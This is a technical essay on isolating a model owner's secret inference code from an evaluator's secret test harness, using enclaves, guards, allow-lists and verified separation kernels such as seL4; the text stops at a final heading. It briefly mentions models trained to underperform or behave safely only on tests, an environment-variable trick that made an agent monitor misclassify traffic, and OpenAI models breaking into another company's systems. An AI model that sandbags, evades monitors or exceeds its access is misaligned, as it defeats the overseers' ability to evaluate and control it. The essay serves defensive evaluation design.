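# Isolating a model owner's serving code from an evaluator's test harness inside secure enclaves

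## The problem, the parties and the hardware terms

A double-blind evaluation tests an AI model without revealing the test material to the model's owner or giving the evaluator the model. Such evaluations rely on enclaves, hardware-protected areas of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. In the simplest form, each party reads the code that will handle the material, then both load their material into one enclave. This does not work when the code is secret. The alternative is to run the owner's serving code and the evaluator's test harness in separate compartments, joined by one narrow channel that both parties can audit.

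The evaluator might be a public safety institute that has written 10,000 prompts to test whether a new model gives real help with biological weapons. It keeps the prompts secret, along with its harness, the program that sends them and collects the answers. The model owner is the company that built the model. It keeps the model's weights secret, which are the learned numbers that determine what the model does. It also protects its inference code, especially the kernels, the low-level GPU programs that make inference fast. The two parties rent a machine from a cloud provider. The host consists of that machine, its operator and the operator's software. Neither party fully trusts the host, because an administrator of an ordinary server can read the memory of any program on it.

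If the institute tests the model through the company's public interface, the company receives every prompt in plain text. Giving the institute the weights would avoid this, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Double Blind Evals* that they knew of no outside evaluator that had received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark. The remaining options are contracts and promises not to log prompts, which are a weak defence against accidents. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in the training of roughly half of 31 models.

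### Three harms to prevent

One harm is that the prompts reach the owner. A benchmark loses its value once the owner has it, even if the owner means well, because the prompts can end up in the data for the next training run. An owner could also misuse the prompts deliberately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for devices that verify what AI hardware is running, singles out the danger that a developer trains its model to underperform on the specific test tasks, or to behave safely only on them.

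Weights or code may also reach the evaluator, or someone who breaks into the evaluator's systems. Once the weights have been copied, no one can take the copy back. Code can reveal a lot about a model even without the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic to designing systems that run models in enclaves, notes that the order and layout of a model's mathematical operations are essentially its architecture.

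The remaining harm is a false result, which can happen without a leak. The owner could serve a tamer model than the one it sells. The harness could report a score that does not match the answers. The host could run a different program and send back invented numbers, which Trask and colleagues call a failure of veracity rather than privacy. Secrecy makes such errors harder to catch because nobody outside the system can read the raw transcripts.

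Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise each party to treat all the others as threat actors. NVIDIA observes in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* that the host's operator also cannot assume that a workload it cannot inspect is benign.

### What the hardware provides

The industry definition of an enclave, or trusted execution environment, comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Under this definition, unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data in use inside an enclave, and they cannot alter the code. Unauthorised parties include other programs on the machine, its operating system, its administrators, the service provider and anyone with physical access.

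Code secrecy is optional under this definition, which matters to an owner with secret kernels. It is optional because the processor needs a program in unencrypted form to start it, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The owner can work around this by starting a small public program that then fetches the secret code from encrypted storage.

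A confidential VM is an enclave that holds a whole virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer made in software, with its own operating system. It shares a physical server with other virtual machines, under a control program called the hypervisor that normally has full access to all of them. With Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts each confidential VM's memory under a separate temporary key that the hypervisor never holds. The processor decrypts data as it reads them from memory and encrypts results as it writes them back. Programs can run inside a confidential VM without changes. Older enclaves such as Intel SGX protect part of a single program, so developers have to split their applications to fit.

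Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to extend to the GPU. A confidential GPU cannot provide it alone. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs NVIDIA's largely closed design from experiments, patents and public documents, describes the confidential GPU as an extension of a confidential VM. The VM's driver and the GPU first agree on a shared secret, from which they derive session keys. The VM then encrypts the data it sends and puts it in a staging area of ordinary memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. Someone who taps the connection between the processor and the GPU gets only ciphertext. Inside the GPU, the data must be unencrypted so that the GPU can compute on it.

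NVIDIA's H100 leaves both the GPU's memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), while the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. The links matter because a large model needs several GPUs. The owner's kernels run unchanged on a confidential GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3% on well-configured machines, compared with 30 to 40% with stock inference software. Each GPU kept its 183 GB of usable memory. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and assumed that the hardware was secure, so their figures cover only performance.

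Before sending weights to a rented machine, the owner needs evidence of what software will receive them. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of that software, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software does. The hardware hashes the first layer of software as the enclave starts. Each layer then hashes the next before handing over control, up to the application.

Attestation is a signed statement of these measurements. The chip signs it with a key derived from secrets burned in at manufacture, and anyone can check the signature using the manufacturer's certificates. The party requesting the statement supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so an old statement can't be reused. The enclave adds its own public key, which lets the party encrypt its material so that only the measured software can decrypt it. The party releases the keys to its secrets only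 if the measurements match the values it expects. A confidential GPU produces a second report, which the party also checks.

An attestation report describes what the machine loaded at the start. According to ANSSI, a confidential VM can add memory pages afterwards, and the report does not include their contents. The usual remedy is a chain in which each piece of software verifies the next before running it, but in 2025 ANSSI found no cloud offering for confidential VMs that let customers audit the whole chain.

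The trusted computing base of a security promise is everything that must work correctly for the promise to hold. An enclave makes it smaller by removing the host's operating system and hypervisor, but it still includes the processor, its firmware, the GPU and all the software inside the enclave. Gu and colleagues stress that the confidential VM has full privileges to configure the GPU, so a break-in to the VM also undermines the GPU's protection.

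An enclave gives only partial protection against the host. The Consortium says it aims to make attacks economically or logically unviable, and acknowledges that states may judge this differently. ANSSI considers the technology insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and notes that hardware vendors place physical attacks outside their scope. It advises users who face such an adversary to choose a provider they trust or to run the enclave on dedicated hardware in a controlled place. ANSSI's view seems right for weights that a foreign intelligence service might want. No enclave prevents the host from switching the machine off at any time.

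The last term, covert channel, is older than all of this hardware. It means a path that carries information although nobody intended it for communication. Lampson (1973) introduced the idea in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, where he asked how a customer could use someone else's program without the program passing on the customer's data. He distinguished covert channels from storage that another program can read later, and from legitimate outputs that can hide a message, such as the bill for the service.

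In the institute's case, the simplest covert channel is timing. Serving code that answers slightly sooner for a 0 and slightly later for a 1 can transmit a prompt to anyone who can time the replies. A side channel leaks information by accident. The Consortium's example is a cryptographic routine that does extra work for every 1 in a secret number, so its running time reveals the proportion of ones. Careful programmers can remove a side channel from their own code, but the evaluator cannot count on the sender to remove a covert channel, because the sender is leaking the information deliberately.

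### Why one enclave does not separate two programs

Suppose the institute and the company load their programs into one confidential VM. The encryption keeps the host from reading the VM's memory, but it doesn't protect the programs from each other, because they share one memory key and one operating system. Either party's code, if it has administrator rights inside the VM, can read the other's memory, just as the host's administrator could on an unprotected server.

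Ghosn, Qian and colleagues (2025) call this a binary trust model in *Tyche*, in which all software inside is treated as trusted and the customer must provide any further separation. Trask and colleagues, who tested a Google DeepMind model on private prompts in an enclave in their pilots, give the same warning about two users sharing one VM.

Attestation solves this problem when both sides can read the code. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a standard puzzle in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without disclosing their balances. They agree on a short program that takes both numbers, prints who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Each reads the program, checks that the enclave's measurement matches it, and only then sends a number. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic depends on the same condition. Its enclave program is a generic loader that every party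 may audit. The loader contains no secrets; the secrets are the model and prompts it loads.

Secret kernels violate the condition. The institute can obtain a hash of them, but if it has never read the code, it can use the hash only to check that the program hasn't changed. If the program did leak data, the institute would probably never find out. As Lampson observed in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, there is generally no indication when a service leaks a customer's confidential data.

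Giving each program its own enclave helps, but it doesn't stop the owner's code from sending the prompts to the owner, which is the harder half of the problem. Inference needs the unencrypted prompts together with the weights, so the owner's code will receive the prompts under any design.

Ghosn and colleagues distinguish confidentiality, which keeps others from reading a component's memory, from encapsulation, which limits what a component can pass on. Two enclaves that exchange encrypted messages have confidentiality with respect to each other, but the hardware does not restrict what one enclave does with data the other has sent it. The institute needs the serving code to be encapsulated because that code handles the prompts, and the company needs the harness to be encapsulated because it receives the model's replies, which carry some information about the weights.

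### The arrangement in outline

The serving compartment holds the weights and runs the owner's inference code on the GPUs, while the evaluation compartment holds the prompts and runs the harness. The two share no memory, and neither has a network connection. The guard, a small program that both parties have reviewed, passes permitted messages between the compartments and blocks everything else. In the simplest case, these messages are prompts going one way and replies going the other, each sent as a list of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Because the guard handles both parties' messages, it belongs to each party's trusted computing base.

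A run goes roughly like this:

1. Both parties sign a launch manifest, a document that lists the permitted measurements, settings and connections.
2. The system starts, and each party checks the attestation against the manifest before it sends anything.
3. The owner releases the keys to its weights and inference code, and the evaluator releases the keys to its prompts and harness.
4. The harness sends the prompts through the guard, collects the replies and scores them.
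5. One thing leaves: a summary whose form the parties agreed beforehand, for instance a pass rate for each category of question. The system then erases the rest.

Ghosn and colleagues built a research prototype of a similar system. In their example, a user, a model owner and a cloud provider distrust one another. The owner's runtime sits in a nested enclave whose memory the surrounding VM cannot read, and the runtime can communicate only with that VM. They measured a 2% slowdown compared with ordinary Linux on the same machine.

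The summary needs as much care as the guard because a harness could hide information about the model in the last digits of a pass rate. The summary is a legitimate output in Lampson's sense, like the bill in his example. Isolation also does little to prevent a false result, since the attested serving program can load the wrong weights and still pass every check on its code.

### The example in numbers

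How much could leak and how long a run takes depend on the sizes of the model, its vocabulary, the prompts and the replies. We assume the company's model has 1 trillion parameters. This is large but not extreme, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the biggest models of 2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion. We also assume its vocabulary, the set of tokens it can read and write, has 131,072 (2 to the power of 17) entries, so it takes 17 bits to specify one token. The prompts are a few paragraphs each, and the replies are long enough for the model to reason before it answers.

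| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 trillion parameters at one byte each (1 TB) |
| Vocabulary | 131,072 tokens (17 bits a token) |
| Secret prompts | 10,000, of 300 tokens each |
| Model output | 2,000 tokens per prompt |

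## Deciding whether code review could make separation unnecessary

Separate compartments take a lot of work, and the parties need them only if at least one side will not let the other read its code. Before they start, they should check whether a contract, a trusted third party or a careful reading of the code would protect them well enough. The standard is mutual privacy, which in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* means that each party learns nothing from the other except the final result of the evaluation.

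### Contracts, neutral hosts and embedded evaluators

The simplest option is a contract in which the owner promises not to log the prompts. This requires no enclave, and the evaluator tests the same software that customers use. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that zero-logging protocols and contracts have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential. All three work for Google, though, and an evaluator cannot check their claim. A crash report or debugging log can keep a copy of a prompt even if everyone means to honour the contract. An evaluator can accept that risk if it can easily replace the prompts or plans to publish them anyway.

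The parties could also give both sets of secrets to a third party. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST opened a similar testing programme, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Data providers submit test sets, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and promises to keep the test data out of training. The first tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, are for models that handle images as well as text. With a neutral host, neither party has to review the other's code, but both have to trust the host with their secrets. That probably suits the developer of a modest model better than the company in the example, which would have to give the host a second copy of its most valuable asset.

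The evaluator can instead work inside the owner's organization. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's internal models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They worked at OpenAI for six days. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

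Such visits can uncover flaws that no set of prompts would. At Anthropic, METR found that changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads from outside its own code, made the monitoring system misclassify agent traffic, which was then much less likely to be checked. But embedding evaluators at the company protects only the owner's secrets. The safeguards that Charnock and colleagues discuss include company-managed devices, supervision, activity logs and screening of whatever the evaluators take away. Evaluators who type secret prompts into a laptop that the owner manages disclose those prompts to the owner.

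Embedding could still help a double-blind test by offering a way to read secret code. Charnock and colleagues point to patent lawsuits, in which one side's experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer at the offices of the other side's lawyers. The experts take no copies, and the lawyers log every inspection. A model owner could let the evaluator's engineers read its kernels on similar terms. It could also require them to wait before joining a competitor, as US law does for some senior bank examiners, who must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. An owner that fears competitors more than it fears the evaluator might accept these terms.

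### Reading all the code

If each party can read everything the other will run, one shared enclave is enough. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which used public material in place of secrets. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's private models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's test material. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud, on a machine with AMD SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100.

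The parties used PySyft, OpenMined's framework for running code on data that the code's author cannot see. Each party supplied a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation against the mocks, then submitted the code with rules on how it could use the real assets. For example, OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes an input policy that ties a function to a particular dataset and an output policy that limits it to one run. Both organisations read and signed all the code. The assets then moved into the enclave over encrypted connections, the result went to the researcher who had started the run, and the enclave shut down.

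The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest writing and approving the computation. This is encouraging for small programs, but it is weak evidence about large ones. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list this as a problem to solve before anyone uses the method on a real proprietary model. The code that runs GPT-2 is also short. A production serving system is far larger and changes often, so reviewers would have to repeat much of their work for each version.

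Reviewers would also have to look for deliberate tricks as well as mistakes, and little would catch what they missed. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), PySyft up to version 0.9.5 did not check submitted code for dangerous operations. Once someone had approved the code, PySyft ran it inside the server's own process without proper isolation, so anyone who got one harmful line past the reviewer could run whatever they liked on the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-546* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

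A program's behaviour also depends on more than its source code. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the enclave system behind WhatsApp's private AI features and found 28 issues, eight of them severe. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes one issue in which the system loaded configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have added an environment variable that made the program load hostile code at start-up, without changing the measurement. A full review therefore also has to cover settings, libraries and the build process.

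### Hiding part of the code behind an allow-list

Trask and colleagues propose a compromise for parties who will show most of their code but not all of it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A secret program consists of functions, which consist of smaller functions. At some depth the pieces are too elementary to be anyone's secret.
2. Many of these pieces only compute. Adding two tensors, which are arrays of numbers, sends nothing out of the enclave and writes nothing to a place from which other software might send it.
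3. A program that calls only such pieces cannot send anything out either, however its author combines them.
4. Inference code written in an open framework such as PyTorch or JAX is a series of calls to public functions, and these frameworks keep networking apart from local computation.
5. The owner can therefore redact the parts that reveal its design, as long as the enclave guarantees that the redacted parts call only functions on an agreed list.

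A tool called syft-restrict verifies the redactions, and the evaluator receives the redacted code with an attestation that the code passed. The evaluator can then approve the code without knowing the order or size of the hidden operations.

The reasoning is sound within its scope. Matrix multiplication takes two tensors and returns a third. A program that makes a million such calls still produces only tensors in the enclave's memory, whether it implements a standard language model or a new design.

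However, much depends on how strict the check is. A Python program can look up functions by name while it runs, so the checker has to forbid that as well as unlisted calls. The frameworks also contain functions that save files, load compiled extensions and pass tensors between machines. The last group is hard to leave off the list for a large model. The 1 TB of weights in the example would fill 12.5 H100s with 80 GB each, before counting working memory, so the serving code has to move data between GPUs constantly.

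The list also doesn't close the timing channel, because hidden code can delay a reply with extra multiplications, and all of those calls would be on the list.

The method protects the owner less well from a redacted harness. The owner's code has no legitimate way to send data to the owner, whereas the harness produces a result that the evaluator receives. If the harness can reach the weights, even joining two strings, which is harmless in the middle of a computation, could put pieces of the weights into that result. Trask and colleagues require the listed functions to be "non-ip-leaking", but whether many functions leak depends on which data they receive and where their output goes, so the owner needs separate limits on both.

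### Why custom kernels defeat the check

Fast inference code includes kernels that owners write themselves, which combine several standard operations into one pass over the data and are tuned to a particular GPU. The rest of the program runs each kernel with a single call. The checker can add the kernel's name to the list but cannot tell what the kernel does, which is the part the owner keeps secret. The first step of the argument then fails, because the program cannot be divided entirely into public functions.

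Checking the machine instructions that make up a kernel does not help much. Nobody owns the instruction to store a number at an address, but whether a store is harmless depends on the address. It could hold the input to the model's next layer or belong to a buffer that another part of the program will send somewhere. Compiled libraries on the main processor are even harder to check. They can open a connection through the operating system without calling any Python function, and they can overwrite the checker's memory if it runs in the same process. The evaluator would have to either analyse the machine code, which means learning the secret, or confine the code from outside.

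The owner could avoid the problem by writing a second, plain version of its inference code from public functions. This version would be slower, but the delay would be acceptable for a test that happens a few times a year. The evaluation in the example produces 20 million tokens of output. If the owner's fast code generates 2,000 tokens a second across all the prompts it handles at once, the run takes just under three hours. A plain version at a fifth of that speed would take about 14 hours. The larger obstacles are the engineering work and the doubt about whether the plain version behaves like the product, since small numerical differences can change a reply.

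### The 2026 evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

The first trial with real secrets on both sides ran into the problem of proprietary code. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced what they call the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model. AVERI is a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, and its founder, Miles Brundage, previously led policy research at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

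AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language for the benchmark's first version. The evaluation used prompts from a reserve set that no model had processed, covering subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute brought its own private prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

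Everything ran in one confidential VM on Google Cloud, using Intel TDX and a single 80 GB H100. The VM held PySyft 0.10, NVIDIA's attestation tools, and Google's software for running Gemini. Google's model server took requests through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same machine. The serving code was already a separate program, but it shared a VM with the software that handled the prompts, so memory encryption did not isolate them from each other.

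AVERI encrypted and decrypted the prompts and outputs itself, and its staff judged the outputs. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the outputs. In the general design by Trask and colleagues, the evaluator receives only aggregate metrics, so AVERI seems to have received more than that design allows. Access to the outputs makes judging easier, but an owner worried about what they reveal would have to agree to share them. The technical report gives neither scores nor the number of prompts, so the trial shows that the procedure works but provides little information about the model.

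Trask and colleagues report that they had planned to run the model using only layers from open-source libraries, but replacing Google's proprietary implementations required too much engineering for the project. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the allow-list could not cover the code it could not inspect. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The evidence about what was running also had two weaknesses. Google publishes the source and expected measurements of the VM's operating system, but outsiders cannot rebuild it and get the same measurement because each build takes private signing keys as an input. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so an evaluator must place more trust in Google.

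These gaps matter more together than separately. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the hardware manufacturer to defeat an enclave. In this trial, the cloud provider, the model owner and the attestation service all belonged to Google, and some of Google's code inside the enclave was unread. A dishonest owner in that position might not need the manufacturer's help. Isaac and colleagues write that Google can "cryptographically verify" that the test data and the model both remain private, but the technical report supports a weaker claim about the test data. The arrangement probably prevents accidental leaks, such as prompts ending up in ordinary server logs and later in training data, but it does not rule out a deliberate leak by the unread code.

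AVERI's decision to accept these terms was reasonable for a first trial, but it is weak evidence that the gap is harmless. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators work without uniform rules and with less power than the companies they assess, so an evaluator who wants access may find it hard to refuse such terms.

The choice of model also limits how far the result generalizes. Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU, and Google had less to lose with it than it would with its newest flagship. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* dates the model's preview to June 2025, more than a year before the announcement. Flash-Lite is also one of the smaller Gemini models, which Google trained with distillation, a method in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, according to *Gemini 2.5*.

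Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA post about the H100 and did not measure it themselves. The vendor tests described earlier found far larger losses with stock inference software, so an evaluator should measure the overhead on its own set-up. Trask and colleagues consider the legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than the hardware.

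### When separation is worth its cost

The parties can go down the following table and stop at the first row that describes their case.

| Situation | Sufficient arrangement |
|---|---|
| The evaluator can replace the prompts cheaply, or is content to rely on the owner's promise | Zero-logging contract |
| The evaluation concerns the owner's internal systems, and the test material is not secret from the owner | Embedded assessment |
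| Both parties trust the same outside body with the weights and the prompts | Neutral host |
| Each party can read all the code, libraries and settings that the other will run, for every version | One shared enclave |
| The only unread code consists of calls to public functions that do nothing but compute, and the parties accept the timing risk | One shared enclave with an allow-list |
| Unread compiled code will handle the prompts, or an unread harness could reach the weights | Separate compartments |

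How much the evaluator should rely on a promise depends on who will use the result. The Decoder reports that Brundage and more than 30 other researchers have proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. The lowest roughly matches today's limited outside testing, and the highest is "treaty-grade", strong enough to support agreements between states. A contract may be adequate at the lowest level, but a rival government would be unlikely to accept a result that relied on unread code working as promised.

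Code review must be repeated every time the kernels change, whereas the parties can reuse a guard as long as the messages keep the same form. For a single test of one model, a supervised reading of the code or a slow version built from public functions may well take less work than separate compartments. The institute in the example has prompts about biological weapons that it cannot easily replace, and it wants to test each new release from a company that keeps its kernels secret. It should first ask the company for a supervised reading, and build separate compartments if the company refuses or if the kernels change faster than the institute's engineers can read them.

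## What military separation kernels and cross-domain guards teach

Armed forces have long wanted to run programs at different secrecy levels on one computer. A headquarters might keep Secret supply records and Top Secret intelligence on the same machine, for users with different clearances. Information may move up from Secret to Top Secret, but not down. The machine must enforce this rule on programs as well as people, because a program can contain hidden code that copies whatever it reads. The institute has the same worry about the company's inference code, so it can use ideas from more than forty years of military designs.

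Early designers of secure systems relied on a security kernel, a core of the operating system that applied one rule to everything on the machine. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, argued that real systems kept needing exceptions to the rule. His example is the program that manages a print queue, which runs at the highest classification level because it has to read files at every level. It should delete a Secret file after printing it, but the kernel forbids a program from changing anything at a lower level. Designers therefore exempted the print program from the rule. They then had to verify that program as well as the kernel, but they had no theory of what to prove about it.

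### One machine that behaves like several

Rushby's alternative starts from physically separate computers. Each user gets a private machine, and dedicated cables connect it to shared services such as a file server. Only the shared services need verification, since they are the only path between users. A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement on one processor. It runs each program in a partition that is indistinguishable from a private machine from the inside, and it carries messages only along declared communication lines. The kernel has no rules about secrecy levels. Small trusted programs in their own partitions decide what may cross a line.

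One of Rushby's examples, a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network, closely resembles the institute's case. A "red" component handles the unencrypted data and a "black" component talks to the network. User data pass between them through an encryption unit, but they must also exchange unencrypted packet headers over a bypass line. The red software is too large and complex to verify, so it might send user data down the bypass. Rushby puts a "censor" on that line to check that each message looks like a legitimate header, and expects a fairly simple one to reduce illicit communication to an acceptable level. In a double-blind evaluation, the owner's inference code corresponds to the red software and the guard to the censor.

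Rushby also worked out how to prove that a kernel has no undeclared communication lines. Two programs communicate through something they share, such as a memory area X. Rushby cuts this line by replacing X with X1 wherever the first program refers to it, and with X2 wherever the second does. If the programs are then completely isolated, X was their only connection.

Proving isolation requires a definition of what each program can see. Let red(s) be the part of the machine's state s that is visible to the red program, and black(s) the part visible to the black one. When the kernel carries out an operation for red and the state changes from s to t, two conditions must hold:

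- red(t) depends only on red(s) and the operation, so nothing of black's can influence the result.
- black(t) = black(s), so black cannot notice that anything happened.

Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next instruction. For example, activity by a black device must not change red(s).

A British defence laboratory had already built a kernel of this kind, the Secure User Environment, which took up about 5,000 words of memory. It was small because its designers accepted strict limits. Each program had a fixed area of memory and kept the processor until it yielded it. The designers also banned direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor, because it bypassed the machine's memory protection. A modern GPU fetches its data by DMA, so a double-blind evaluation cannot ban it in the serving compartment.

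### MILS and the certification of INTEGRITY-178B

Engineers built on Rushby's idea with an approach called multiple independent levels of security (MILS). A separation kernel runs beneath a set of partitions. Some hold ordinary software, perhaps including a whole operating system, and others hold small trusted components such as filters. Evaluators can then examine the trusted components one at a time. Makers of embedded systems were especially interested. NSA's *IA Guidance Executive Summary* explains that handling several classification levels on one processor reduces size, weight and power.

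In 2007, the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, published formal requirements for separation kernels in the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (SKPP). It was the first profile for a high-robustness product that the US government sanctioned, according to *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010). Its best-known result is the evaluation of INTEGRITY-178B, Green Hills Software's operating system for aircraft and weapons.

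*Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), a report from NIAP, the US government's product evaluation programme, describes a kernel in which a system architect declares every partition, resource and permitted exchange in a fixed configuration file. Its testing was unusually thorough. The developer's automated tests exercised every instruction and branch in the code, an outside laboratory reran them, and an NSA team attacked the kernel with its own tools. The team concluded that the kernel could resist attackers of high ability.

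The approval covered only one version of the software on one circuit board with one type of PowerPC processor, and the evaluated product contained no device drivers. A newer version needed another evaluation, which the laboratory finished in January 2011, nearly three years after the first. The assurance rating is also confusing. According to the 2008 report, the product technically meets none of the standard assurance levels because the SKPP had its own requirements, but NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) for the newer version lists "EAL 6+", near the top of the standard scale.

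In the evaluation, NIAP also assumed that programs running on the kernel would be trustworthy enough not to use any covert channels it might have, an assumption the institute cannot make. The kernel could close most such channels and slow the rest to any chosen rate, but doing so reduced performance. A customer who needed a guaranteed rate had to contract with Green Hills for more analysis, because the company did not normally release its covert-channel report.

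NSA withdrew the SKPP in 2011. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* cites difficulties with keeping assurance up to date, and with scalability, cost and complexity on "complex commodity platforms". Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) reports that the agency still called separation kernels a sound design choice but wanted to judge each system as a whole, in its setting.

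In the same article, two vendors disagree about the value of the old certificate. SYSGO, which sells a competing kernel, says the certified version never received fixes for flaws found after 2011. Green Hills concedes that this is "technically correct" but calls it irrelevant, saying that it gives customers newer versions with equivalent evidence and that nobody has published a vulnerability in INTEGRITY-178. Few outsiders can examine such a product, so the lack of published vulnerabilities is modest evidence of its security. SYSGO has the stronger general argument, because a certificate for a fixed version loses value as attacks improve and does not cover any repaired version.

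### The seL4 proof

A mathematical proof can show, within its assumptions, that a kernel has no undeclared communication lines, which testing cannot do. seL4 is a microkernel, an operating system kernel cut down to the minimum. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented a machine-checked proof that seL4's 8,830 lines of C code control the flow of information between partitions.

The seL4 proof establishes a version of noninterference. If two runs of the machine look the same to partition P but differ in the secrets of another partition, which may not send anything to P, the runs must continue to look the same to P, whatever the other partition does. The seL4 version is "intransitive", which means A may send to B through C even though A may not send to B directly. The institute and the company need this pattern, with the guard as C.

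In their threat model, Murray and colleagues assume that every program outside the kernel is malicious, that all these programs cooperate, and that they were written with knowledge of the entire system's code. An evaluator can therefore apply the result to inference code it has never read.

The proof took 51 person-months, on top of an earlier proof that the C code does what its specification requires. Murray and colleagues estimate that the earlier proof took about 25 person-years, while Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts it at 11, excluding reusable tools. Heiser notes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so nobody should expect a similar proof for a production inference system.

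The work exposed channels that surprised even longtime seL4 users. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition that dropped its own reference might learn whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring a spare reference that no partition can delete.

Ordinary messages were also a problem because if a sender has to wait until the receiver is ready, the delay reveals something about the receiver, and information flows backwards through a channel meant to be one-way. In the set-up covered by the proof, partitions communicate through signals that never make the sender wait, or through memory that one side can only read. A guard's designer has to watch for the same leak wherever one compartment waits for the other.

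seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users must still trust. The hardware must work as described, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code and 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm) must be correct. Devices must not use DMA, or someone must verify the software that controls them. The information-flow proof further requires fixed lines between partitions and devices that do not interrupt the processor. It also applies to only one processor core.

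The proof's largest omission is timing channels, which it cannot rule out because its underlying model has no detailed notion of time. Murray and colleagues name two such channels in seL4. Partitions share the processor's caches, so one can slow another down by evicting its data. A partition can also make a system call just before its turn ends, which delays the start of the next turn. System builders can flush or divide the caches and refuse late calls, but these measures slow the system. Murray and colleagues doubt that anyone can eliminate timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and in 2026 Heiser still described the problem as work in progress.

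The extent of the proof depends on the processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with its announcement in *seL4 News* that the 64-bit Arm proof is complete.

| Processor family | C code matches specification | Information-flow proof |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (one board) | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes | No |

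Confidential VMs based on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP run on x86 processors, and the verified x86 version of seL4 does not support running virtual machines. No verified version covers the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach by DMA. A confidential VM with several cores and a GPU therefore falls outside the proof in at least four ways. The parties could still use seL4 there as a well-designed kernel, but they could not claim that the proof covers their system. That claim would be easier to make for a guard running alone on a small Arm or RISC-V computer.

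Recent fixes to seL4 show that the remaining risk lies in code its proofs do not verify. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports a fix for a possible crash in cache maintenance, which the proofs assume to be correct. The next release followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and Anthropic reported a number of the problems. Reviewers with limited time should probably start with such code.

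### Guards and one-way devices

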